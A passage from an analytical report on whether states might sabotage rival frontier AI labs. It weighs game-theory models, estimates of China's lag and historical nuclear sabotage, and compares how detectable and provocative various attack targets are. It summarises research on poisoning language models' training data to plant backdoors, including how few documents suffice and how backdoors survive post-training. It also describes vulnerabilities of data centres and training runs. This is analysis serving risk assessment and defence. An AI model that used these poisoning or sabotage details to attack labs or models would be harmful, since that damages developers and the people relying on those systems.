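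This is the clearest support in these models for the idea that a larger lag makes a state more reckless. By racing while the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and it has less to lose because it would probably have come second anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", but the Laggard only races and does not interfere with the Frontrunner's project.

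In the model, the Laggard's chance also depends on what the Frontrunner does. If both race, the Laggard's chance goes back to 12 per cent, but if the Laggard pauses while the Frontrunner races, it falls to 3 per cent. Cutting corners then only stops the Laggard from falling further behind. This is when it would have the most reason to look for another way to slow the Frontrunner down, but the model includes no such option. Mutual racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, so a bigger gap can make the race as a whole less intense while making the weaker state more willing to take risks.

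The paper assumes that each state chooses once, that both agree on how bad a loss of control would be, and that the race ends when one of them wins. These assumptions favour its conclusion that a moratorium, or agreed halt, could be in each state's interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The finding about the Laggard is less open to suspicion of bias, because it implies that a moratorium would be harder to achieve.

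### Bargaining instead

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, this would be true only if the shared danger were large compared with the advantage of coming first, and each country believed the other was holding back.

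The lagging state may have little to offer the leader in return for giving up a likely victory, because the lagging state would probably lose the race anyway. The threat of sabotage could improve its bargaining position. With the original numbers and p at 40 per cent, the lagging state expects to lose 40 if it does nothing and 28.5 if it attacks. It would accept any deal that reduced its expected loss below 28.5, and the leader might offer one to avoid the attack.

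The United States and China have managed small agreements on AI. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) cites their leaders' November 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the report, AGI is likely to raise tensions but also to give both countries reasons to cooperate, for instance against terrorists who might use it to design new weapons. On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese record of their meeting was short and added little detail.

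Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so neither would do much to reassure a government that feared losing the race. But they keep open a channel through which the two governments could negotiate such limits, and a state that expects results from the talks has a reason to postpone an attack.

### Models and games that include sabotage

Philip Root's model for RAND is unusual because it lets both countries choose sabotage. In the simplest version, both do, although both would do better if they cooperated. Root then adds repeated rounds of play, pre-emptive strikes, and the possibility that AGI will suddenly produce "wonder weapons". Each addition makes the competition more unstable.

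Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, so the result for repeated rounds is surprising. A country that expects to meet its rival again can hold back now and threaten to punish cheating later. But the threat is weaker if AGI might arrive first and end the game, which is why Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event. They also note that a country can punish only the cheating it detects, and covert sabotage is difficult to detect.

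Root finds that cooperation to stop the spread of AGI can become worthwhile when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others and systems that do not do what their developers intend. In both models, then, fear of AI itself can restrain a race that fear of the rival has started. In a model with sabotage, though, the same fear could give a state a reason to attack any project it thought was out of control.

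People may not behave as these models predict. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors in the AI race might resort to cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, either to protect a lead or to stop someone else from reaching AGI first. The designers also want to learn how players' beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect the risks they are willing to take. In the inequality, this is the effect of a change in p on the decision.

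RAND has published only initial observations and hypotheses from the first plays of the game. Such games are useful for finding options and misunderstandings that a formula leaves out, but like the RAND exercise described earlier, they are weak evidence of what a real government would do.

Another set of games gives some evidence about d, the chance of being identified. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which players acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China began with an online campaign that exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible and decide on a response in time for it to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart.

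If a saboteur attacks to gain a few months, being identified late is almost as good as never being identified. But the scenario scripted the moves of the players' opponents, so it does not show that China would choose such a campaign. It also ended after two hours, whereas a real investigation could last years and R could still arrive long after the attack.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag vary, and the people who build Chinese models are among the more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies a less than 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought catching up in three to five years was realistic.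 The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports all three views.

By September 2026 several Chinese models had climbed the global rankings, but researchers in China still said they trailed American labs by "months or more", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). These are informed opinions, but the researchers also have reasons to stress the gap, since a lab that wants more chips or state support has little to gain by announcing that it has caught up.

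Analysts can measure the lag more directly as the time between an American model first reaching a certain test score and a Chinese model matching it. They also often compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because American companies also release open models and Chinese companies can keep their best ones closed.

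A test of general ability is weak evidence of whether a model could help a government win a war. A hacking test is closer to what worries security officials, but a country could be months behind at hacking and even with the leader at designing weapons, or the reverse. Distillation can also make a follower look closer than it is, since a model trained to imitate the leader's answers may do well on tests even if its developers can't make the next advance themselves.

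Almost all of these comparisons use released models. If the American lab in the example had finished its model three months before releasing it, the real lag would be seven months. An attack that delayed the lab by three months would then leave the attacker four months behind instead of the one month it had expected.

On computing power, however, the executives in Beijing estimated that American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and they blamed export controls for part of the difference. In the contest model, a state with one unit of capacity facing a leader with ten has about a 9 per cent chance of winning. Destroying a tenth of the leader's capacity would raise that to 10 per cent. Against a leader with a hundred units, the same proportional damage would barely change the odds. To make much difference, an attack would have to hit something that extra data centres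 could not replace, such as a single critical training run or a bottleneck in the supply of chips.

These measurements describe the gap on particular tests or in particular resources. None of them gives p, which depends on whether a lead of months would become a lasting advantage.

### Whether Beijing thinks it is losing a race to AGI

Chinese leaders think AI matters to the rivalry with the United States. Mint reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground between the two countries. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. He has also complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which Mint interprets as a reference to US chip export controls.

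China seems less focused on AGI than American companies are. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI in use throughout the economy, in ways the state can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to government policy and partly to the constraints on Chinese industry. If the government chose to put AI into factories because it thinks the benefits lie there, it will not be very worried about reaching AGI second, but it might be very worried if it settled for factories because it cannot get enough chips.

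Beijing is also spending heavily to build its own AI, which is one alternative to sabotage. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which draws on the New York Times. In his New Year address for 2026, Xi praised Chinese AI models for racing ahead and spoke of "breakthroughs" in domestic chips, according to the Bulgarian business site Money.bg. The speech is only weak evidence that Xi does not expect China to lose, because leaders rarely admit in a New Year address that they are losing.

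Chinese state media sometimes reject the idea of a race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading technological powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. A country that is behind would be wise to make this argument even if its leaders didn't believe it, so the piece is weak evidence of what they think. Still, its reference to domination suggests that the fear of being dominated, which is central to the case for sabotage, is familiar in Beijing.

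China's official warnings about AI have become stronger. According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned on 16 November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The leaders of Chinese labs have also begun to talk openly about self-improving AI, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely.

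A government that took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously would be more likely to think a few months' lead could be decisive. The *Qiushi* article is about losing control of AI, not about an American victory, and it does not call for anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If the leadership thinks the same way, it could accept that China is behind and still put p much nearer to 5 per cent than to 40.

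That could change quickly, and American politicians may help to change it. In September 2026, Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Chinese officials may discount this boast, having heard many like it. But the inequality depends on what they believe about the leading country's prospects, and repeated American promises to stay ahead for good give them a reason to expect a permanent lead.

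## The kinds of interference and the delay each could cause

A government that expected a permanent American lead and decided to disrupt it would have to choose a target. A frontier lab needs researchers, data, chips, electricity, cooling, buildings and permission to build them, and a rival could interfere with any of these. The targets differ in how long an attack would delay the lab, whether the lab would realise it had been attacked, and how its government would react.

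Barnett and Scher list several methods, including poisoning web data, interfering with power supplies and striking data centres, but they treat how well each would work as an open research question. Most claims about delay are therefore inferences from how labs work, supported by a few experiments and expert estimates.

### Staff, data and the model itself

Insiders are useful to a saboteur mainly because they give access to other targets. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for the company Gladstone AI and concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They point to researchers with family or financial ties to mainland China, whom Beijing could pressure. Outsiders can't check the claim, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the report is heavily redacted. Even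 if the claim is true, spies inside a lab may never sabotage it.

A rival could lure researchers away, threaten them or, at the extreme, kill them. Losing a few people would probably delay a lab by weeks or months, since their colleagues know most of what they knew. An assassination would cause a similar delay but might provoke almost as much anger as a missile strike, so it seems a poor choice unless the person is very hard to replace.

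Training data is easier to reach because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. A saboteur could publish pages meant to make the model worse in general or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. The lab might never notice, and if it did, a misleading web page would be weak proof of a foreign attack. To recover, the lab would have to find the bad documents and repeat any training that used them, which could take days for a short final stage or months for the whole run.

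The training run can fail obviously, with the machines stopping, or it can continue with hidden damage and produce a worse model. A stoppage usually causes little delay, because labs regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. If a lab saves one every six hours, a crash sets it back by at most six hours of training plus the time needed to repair the machines. Hidden damage can cause a far longer delay, because every checkpoint saved since the damage began may be faulty.

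After training, a saboteur could delete or alter the weights. Deletion is obvious, and the lab could easily reverse it if it had another copy, but otherwise it would have to train the model again. A subtle alteration might go unnoticed for longer, though the lab could find it by comparing the file with a clean copy.

A state that steals a lab's weights might also want to damage the lab. Several of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought it a very real possibility that China would watch an American lab approach superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then quietly sabotage the lab while Chinese companies finished the work. Sabotage after the theft could stop the gap from reopening, which partly answers the earlier argument that a state able to copy has little reason to sabotage. The state would also have less reason by then to protect its access to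 the lab.

### Chips, power and buildings

Interfering with the supply of chips would limit future data centres but do little to stop a training run already under way, because the lab already has the chips for it. Harris and Harris note that most production and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. Destroying the plants there could therefore cause a very long delay, but it would be an attack on Taiwan as well as on American AI, and it would harm every other buyer of the chips.

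A manufacturer could interfere more quietly by tampering with parts before delivery, which the buyer might discover late or not at all, or just by delivering slowly. Harris and Harris predict that Chinese suppliers of generators, transformers and other equipment will put China's own data centres first, and that American customers will blame the longer waits on high demand or shipping problems. Slow delivery doesn't damage anything, so it isn't sabotage in the usual sense, but it could delay the leader as much as a successful attack.

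Power and cooling equipment is easier to disrupt because it is complicated and often stands outside the building. It also breaks down without sabotage. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that sudden swings in AI data centres' demand for electricity make batteries, generators and cooling systems fail or wear out much sooner than expected. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), power and cooling problems reportedly took one of OpenAI's giant Stargate data centres, in Abilene, Texas, offline for days at a time. At a smaller site in Virginia, the gas turbines stopped for 24 hours and the operators ran the site on diesel generators.

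These cases suggest that ordinary faults cause delays of hours or days. Destroying a large transformer, which converts grid electricity to a voltage the site can use, could cause a much longer delay, because few factories make them and only two American plants can. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, but elsewhere puts them at more than two years. It draws these estimates from government and grid-reliability reports of 2023 and 2024 and from private analyses, and describes them as medians that vary with capacity and local permits.

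But these are waiting times for new orders. An operator with a spare transformer would only have to install it, and a government could move an important site to the front of the queue. Harris and Harris accept that special legal powers could shorten the wait considerably.

Harris and Harris also offer the closest thing to an estimate of repair time for a whole data centre. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for weaknesses. The pair then asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get back online after a strike on one key component. He answered, "A year? Six months at least." The facility had cost about $2 billion, and they estimated the attack would cost $20,000 to $30,000.

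The estimate comes from one person's spoken answer about a hypothetical attack on an unnamed site. The published version doesn't identify the component, so other engineers can't judge whether six months is reasonable. Harris and Harris were also arguing for much tighter security. They report that cheap additions to the building would block the simplest form of the attack. Still, six months to a year is plausible for a site that has to wait for a part on back order, and it fits the transformer figures if the operator can get a replacement ahead of other buyers.

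An attack on a building may delay the lab by less time than the repairs take. If the site held a fifth of the lab's computing power and the rest of the work could continue elsewhere, six months of repairs would set the lab back about 1.2 months. If the lab's most important training run could only take place at that site, the delay might be close to six months. Wildeford and Delaney expect computing to become less tied to particular places, which would move labs towards the first case.

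An attack on the building itself would be very provocative, because it would probably kill people and the victim could not mistake it for a fault. It might also disrupt much more than AI research. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centres have become more valuable targets because federal agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI for everyday decisions, cybersecurity and emergencies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial power and servers as private industry. A strike meant to delay a training run could therefore look like an attempt to blind American commanders at the start of a war.

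### Permission to build

A lab that wants to grow also needs planning permission, power connections and some tolerance from local residents. According to Malik's article, protesters rallied at the Texas Capitol in July 2026 against the expansion of data centres. Residents near the Virginia site complained of burning lungs and noise when the diesel generators were running, and a local official called for new laws. Axios also reports a regulatory setback for the off-grid approach that could contribute to a years-long delay.

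None of this is evidence of foreign interference, and people who live beside a row of diesel generators have their own reasons to object. But a rival could cheaply amplify such complaints, as in the RAND games where the opponent began with an online campaign about AI and job losses. The lab wouldn't know how much of the opposition came from abroad. This method would delay future data centres, so it suits a government that thinks it has years left. If the lab's government discovered the campaign, it might expel a few diplomats but would be unlikely to start a war.

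The table compares the eight dependencies. The recovery times for power and buildings are based on the estimates and outages above, and the others are rough judgements.

| Dependency | Would the lab notice? | Likely recovery | How provocative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Departures, yes; a recruited insider, often not | Weeks to months | Low for recruitment, very high for killing |
| Training data | Often not | Days to a full new run | Low |
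| Training run | A crash, at once; hidden damage, perhaps not | Hours to months | Low to moderate |
| Stored weights | Deletion, yes; small changes, perhaps not | Hours with a clean copy, a full new run without | Moderate |
| Chips and their supply | Destruction, yes; tampering or slow delivery, perhaps not | Months to years | Low for slow delivery, very high for destruction |
| Cooling and power | The outage, yes; its cause, perhaps not | Days to years | Moderate to high |
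| Data-centre building | Yes | Six months to a year, perhaps more | Very high |
| Permission to build | The opposition, yes; its source, perhaps not | Months to years | Low |

The methods that reliably cause the longest delays tend to be the ones a victim would punish most. Slow deliveries and planning disputes are exceptions, but they take a long time to have any effect. A government that wanted a useful delay soon, with a low risk of retaliation, would be drawn to sabotaging the training run.

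### Why damage to training might pass for bad luck

The training run is an attractive target mainly because its unpredictability, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, gives saboteurs cover. Chips fail, software has bugs and researchers choose poor settings, so a lab with a disappointing model would probably look for its own mistake first. It would lose the time spent on the bad run and on the search, and the saboteur would face little risk of retaliation.

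This explains why covert damage to training comes up so often, but Hendrycks and colleagues assert that labs would mistake the damage for bad luck without measuring how often large training runs fail. The power and cooling failures show that accidental outages happen, but not that a lab would mistake a deliberately weakened model for one that had simply turned out worse than expected.

Some aspects of training are also quite predictable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) recalls the well-known finding that a model's error on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. A lab can fit that curve to small, cheap models and use it to forecast a large one's performance. If the large run does much worse than the forecast, the lab knows something is wrong, even if it does not know what.

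The saboteur therefore has to keep the damage small. If a lab's forecasts were usually right to within 2 per cent, damage below 2 per cent might go unnoticed, but the lab already copes with that much variation by chance. The lab would notice damage large enough to delay it by several months.

Checkpoints limit the delay when a lab notices the damage. A lab that discovers a problem on day 60 of a 90-day run, and traces its start to day 50, can resume from a checkpoint saved on day 50 and lose about ten days. If the damage began on day 1, the lab may have to start again. Researchers have resumed training this way in a data poisoning experiment. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued training an openly published model from a checkpoint halfway through its run, as described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

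Repeating a run helps only if the lab changes whatever caused the failure. A second run on the same poisoned data or faulty machines may go wrong in the same way, and the lab might then conclude that the research idea was bad and abandon it. This could be worse than a crash. But if the lab moves the run to other machines or removes part of the data and the model improves, it has learned where to look for the cause.

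Repeated sabotage is also harder to pass off as chance. If one run in four disappoints for innocent reasons, a single disappointment is weak evidence of sabotage, but four in a row would happen by chance only about once in 256 times. A saboteur that had to spoil run after run to delay the leader by a year would probably be discovered, or at least prompt the lab to investigate.

### What the poisoning experiments found

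The best experimental evidence on covert interference concerns backdoors planted through training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

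The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, following a standard rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight combinations, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained every version three times, making 72 models.

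The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

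The same pattern appeared in two further experiments. In one, the researchers restarted a model from a checkpoint, and the trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adjusts a finished model, and the trigger made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

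This is strong evidence against the idea that a huge training set dilutes poison until it is harmless, but much weaker evidence about sabotage of a frontier lab. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the main experiment produced a simple behaviour, gibberish, in models much smaller than frontier ones. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful and safe assistant. In the checkpoint experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

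A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands. The backdoor survived when they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data in the first stage of training and kept the later stages clean. In their most successful version, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest model.

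The figure allows for 32 attempts, so it is higher than the chance of success in a single attempt, though an agent that works all day gives an attacker many chances. Another version of the attack succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of prompts with the same model, so success depended heavily on the attack's design.

Hu and colleagues also trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data took about 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in the 2025 study's 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, a much weaker result than 92.7 per cent. All three model sizes had the same amount of data, so the finding that larger models are more vulnerable does not show what happens when the data grows too, as it does at frontier labs.

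An attacker may be able to get enough poison into the data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset. That is more than Hu and colleagues needed. However, a frontier lab may filter its data or rely less on such sources, so less of the altered text might end up in training.

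### Why a backdoor is not a slowdown

None of these backdoors would have delayed a lab's release of the model, because the model worked normally until the trigger appeared, as the attackers intended. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates backdoors from a cruder kind of poisoning that lowers a model's performance on everything. The cruder kind is what a state would need in order to slow a rival down. Halder and colleagues studied it by training pairs of models that were alike except that one had poisoned data, then comparing their perplexity on clean text. They found that the damage roughly follows

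Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the proportional rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as the poison becomes rarer. If a is 2, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should normally be 2 if the model responds smoothly to poison. Training moves a model towards the settings with the lowest error. Near those settings, a small amount of poison barely raises the error, just as a small push barely raises a ball resting at the bottom of a valley. In their real training runs, though, the exponent was not a whole number. They show how this could happen using a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples hold much of the useful information. A system that learns from those examples is also vulnerable to extreme poison.

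In the simplified model, the exponent is 2 − 2/q if data is very plentiful relative to model size, and q/(q + 2) if data and model size grow together. A larger q means extreme examples are rarer. When q is 4, the exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67.

Even with the lower exponent, a saboteur would be unlikely to slow a lab with a few hundred documents. If poisoning 1 per cent of the data raised perplexity by 5 per cent, poisoning the share in the 2025 study, 0.00016 per cent, would raise it by about 0.015 per cent with an exponent of 0.67 and about 0.00001 per cent with an exponent of 1.5. A fitted curve is unreliable when extrapolated this far, but a lab would not notice a rise of either size. To poison 1 per cent of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the saboteur would have to plant 100 billion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many as in 250 documents.

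The theory is new and rests on small models, with one of the main results coming from a model of 774 million parameters. Halder and colleagues found that both *C* and *a* rose with model size. These changes have opposite effects when there is little poison, so it isn't clear whether a frontier model would be harmed more or less. Their work does establish that the number of documents needed for a backdoor is almost no guide to the number needed to make a model worse.

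### Delay, lasting damage and lost trust

Most interference with a single run or building causes a one-off delay. The lab repairs the damage and continues at its old speed, a few weeks or months behind schedule. Interference with the supply of chips or with permission to build has a longer effect because it slows the lab's growth. The gap between the two countries keeps shrinking as long as the shortage lasts, provided the saboteur does not suffer from it too.

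A backdoor causes no delay until the lab discovers or suspects it, but then the lab has to decide whether it can still use the model. A chatbot that might write gibberish is merely embarrassing, but a military could hardly use a system that might obey an enemy's signal. Delaney points out that China might get this effect just by claiming to have planted a flaw. Hu and colleagues' results seem to strengthen that point, because the poisoned models' ordinary test scores gave no hint of the backdoor, so American engineers could not refute the claim just by showing that the model performed well.

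Doubts about one model could also extend to later ones, since labs use existing models to produce training data for new ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison hidden in data that one model generates for training another. The models trained on this data in its experiments included GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, and the poison could survive defences that inspect or clean the data. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, but only if the defender had enough trusted data. A lab that found a backdoor in an old model might therefore have to check every later model that had learned from it, which could take longer than repairing a cooling system.

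Whether a rival would want this result depends on what it fears. If it fears American domination, a model that the US government dares not use in war is nearly as good as no model. But if it fears that the Americans will lose control of a superintelligence, it would want to stop the training run, because a hidden flaw could make matters worse. The lab would go on building the same powerful system, with one more behaviour it did not know about.

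### Why several labs are harder to stop than one

A successful attack on the leading lab delays its country only until the next lab catches up. Suppose a country has three frontier labs, with the second two months behind the first and the third five months behind the first. An attack that sets the first lab back six months delays the country by two months, because the second lab then reaches the same capabilities first. If the attacker sets the first two labs back six months each, the country is delayed by five months, until the third lab catches up. The attacker has to hit all three labs to delay the country by the full six months.

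Every extra operation can fail and can expose the attacker. If each has a 60 per cent chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of hitting all three labs is about 22 per cent. The average delay to the country, counting partial successes, is 2.5 months. If investigators also have a 20 per cent chance of tracing each operation, they have about a 49 per cent chance of tracing at least one. Against a country with a single lab, one operation would cause an average delay of 3.6 months with only a 20 per cent chance of exposure.

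These numbers probably overstate the delay an attacker could cause, because the first attack would put the other labs on guard. Researchers from the damaged lab might also join its competitors, or the government might lend them its spare computing power. But the second lab may be weaker than it looks if it has been following the damaged lab's ideas.

Having several competing labs offers less protection when they depend on the same things. They buy chips from the same few plants, order transformers from the same factories and collect the same public web pages. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, warns that only a handful of companies build the foundation models on which other industries rely, so a weakness in one model can spread to all the software built on it. An attacker can affect several labs with one operation against a shared supplier, but this also harms many countries outside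 the dispute. The attacker may harm itself too, since its own labs could collect the poisoned web pages and its own companies could run short of chips. A country already cut off from the best chips by export controls would have less to lose from a shortage.

An American national project that merged the labs would lose most of the protection of having several. In the example, the merged project would have to reduce the attacker's chance of success from 60 to about 42 per cent just to bring the average delay back down to 2.5 months.

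## What states have done to rival programmes so far

Most estimates of how long sabotage would delay an AI lab are guesses, because no state is publicly known to have tried it. Governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes, though, and historians and inspectors have had years to work out what those attacks achieved. Like frontier AI, a nuclear programme depends on scarce inputs and a few large sites, and it can change the balance of power if it succeeds. But a lab can copy its model weights to another building overnight, which is impossible with a reactor. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of why governments attack than of how quickly a lab would recover.

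### Norwegian heavy water

During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor that could run on natural uranium. Such a reactor could in principle have made plutonium for a bomb. The only plant in German-held Europe that produced heavy water in quantity was at Vemork in Norway.

The Allies needed several attempts to stop Germany's supply of heavy water. In November 1942 British troops sent by glider crashed before reaching the plant, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water and destroyed about half a tonne of it, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked the plant that November, killing about 20 civilians, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying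 it, killing 18 people.

The German physicist Kurt Diebner later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for his country's failure to get a reactor running before the war ended. The attacks on the Norwegian plant may have delayed the reactor by a year or more, but they probably did not delay a bomb, because Germany would have been far from having one even with a working reactor. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how the German army concluded in early 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. Germany repaired the plant after the commando raid but never turned its nuclear research into a crash programme.

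Many Allied scientists had wrongly feared that Germany was ahead in the race to build an atomic bomb. This makes Vemork the best historical example of sabotage by states that thought they were losing a race. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they had little extra retaliation to fear.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq was due to start it. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Iran had bombed the site the previous September, during its war with Iraq, but had done little damage.

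How long Israel's raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. Israeli officials had feared that Iraq would have one by the mid-1980s, and it still had none in 1991, when war and international inspections ended its programme. If they were right, the raid delayed the bomb by at least five years. But French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching Osirak, so it would have been hard for Iraq to make plutonium there in secret.

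In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer says she thinks the Osirak raid was counterproductive. In her account, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a real weapons programme, and the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one. The covert programme relied on enriching uranium, a harder and slower route than plutonium, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

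Both sides of this dispute can accept that Israel's raid made Iraq's path to a bomb longer. But Iraq then pursued one with more determination and in secret, and inspectors learned the scale of the effort only after the 1991 war. A government whose commercial data centre had been bombed might similarly replace it with a secret state project, which its rival would find harder to monitor or attack.

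### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran spun at high speed to enrich uranium. The worm took over the industrial controllers that set the speed, sped up and slowed down some of the machines beyond what they could withstand, and hid the changes from the operators. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

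In December 2010, David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the Stuxnet worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. They based the estimate on reports from international inspectors, who had seen Iran removing centrifuges from the site. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges it had removed.

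Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in June 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that experts inside and outside the government doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing during that period and that any setback was temporary. The lower estimates seem more reliable, because the officials had a reason to think well of an expensive secret operation and Barzashka could check her conclusion against the inspectors' counts. Iran might still have expanded even faster without the worm, and centrifuge counts cannot rule that out.

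After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges and developed better ones, although it had planned some of this before the discovery. It also built up its own hacking forces. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks that had disrupted the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. If the attacks were partly revenge for Stuxnet, they came late and hit companies that had no connection to centrifuges.

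Stuxnet is the nuclear case most similar to covertly damaging a training run. According to Sanger, the attackers wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and for a time the engineers did. The attack took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment, and it broke about a ninth of the centrifuges, a modest result for two of the world's most capable intelligence services.

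### The strike on China that Washington dropped

In the early 1960s the United States considered stopping China from getting nuclear weapons, and American officials studied options including air strikes and covert sabotage. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was alarmed and wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside. His envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow in July 1963, without success.

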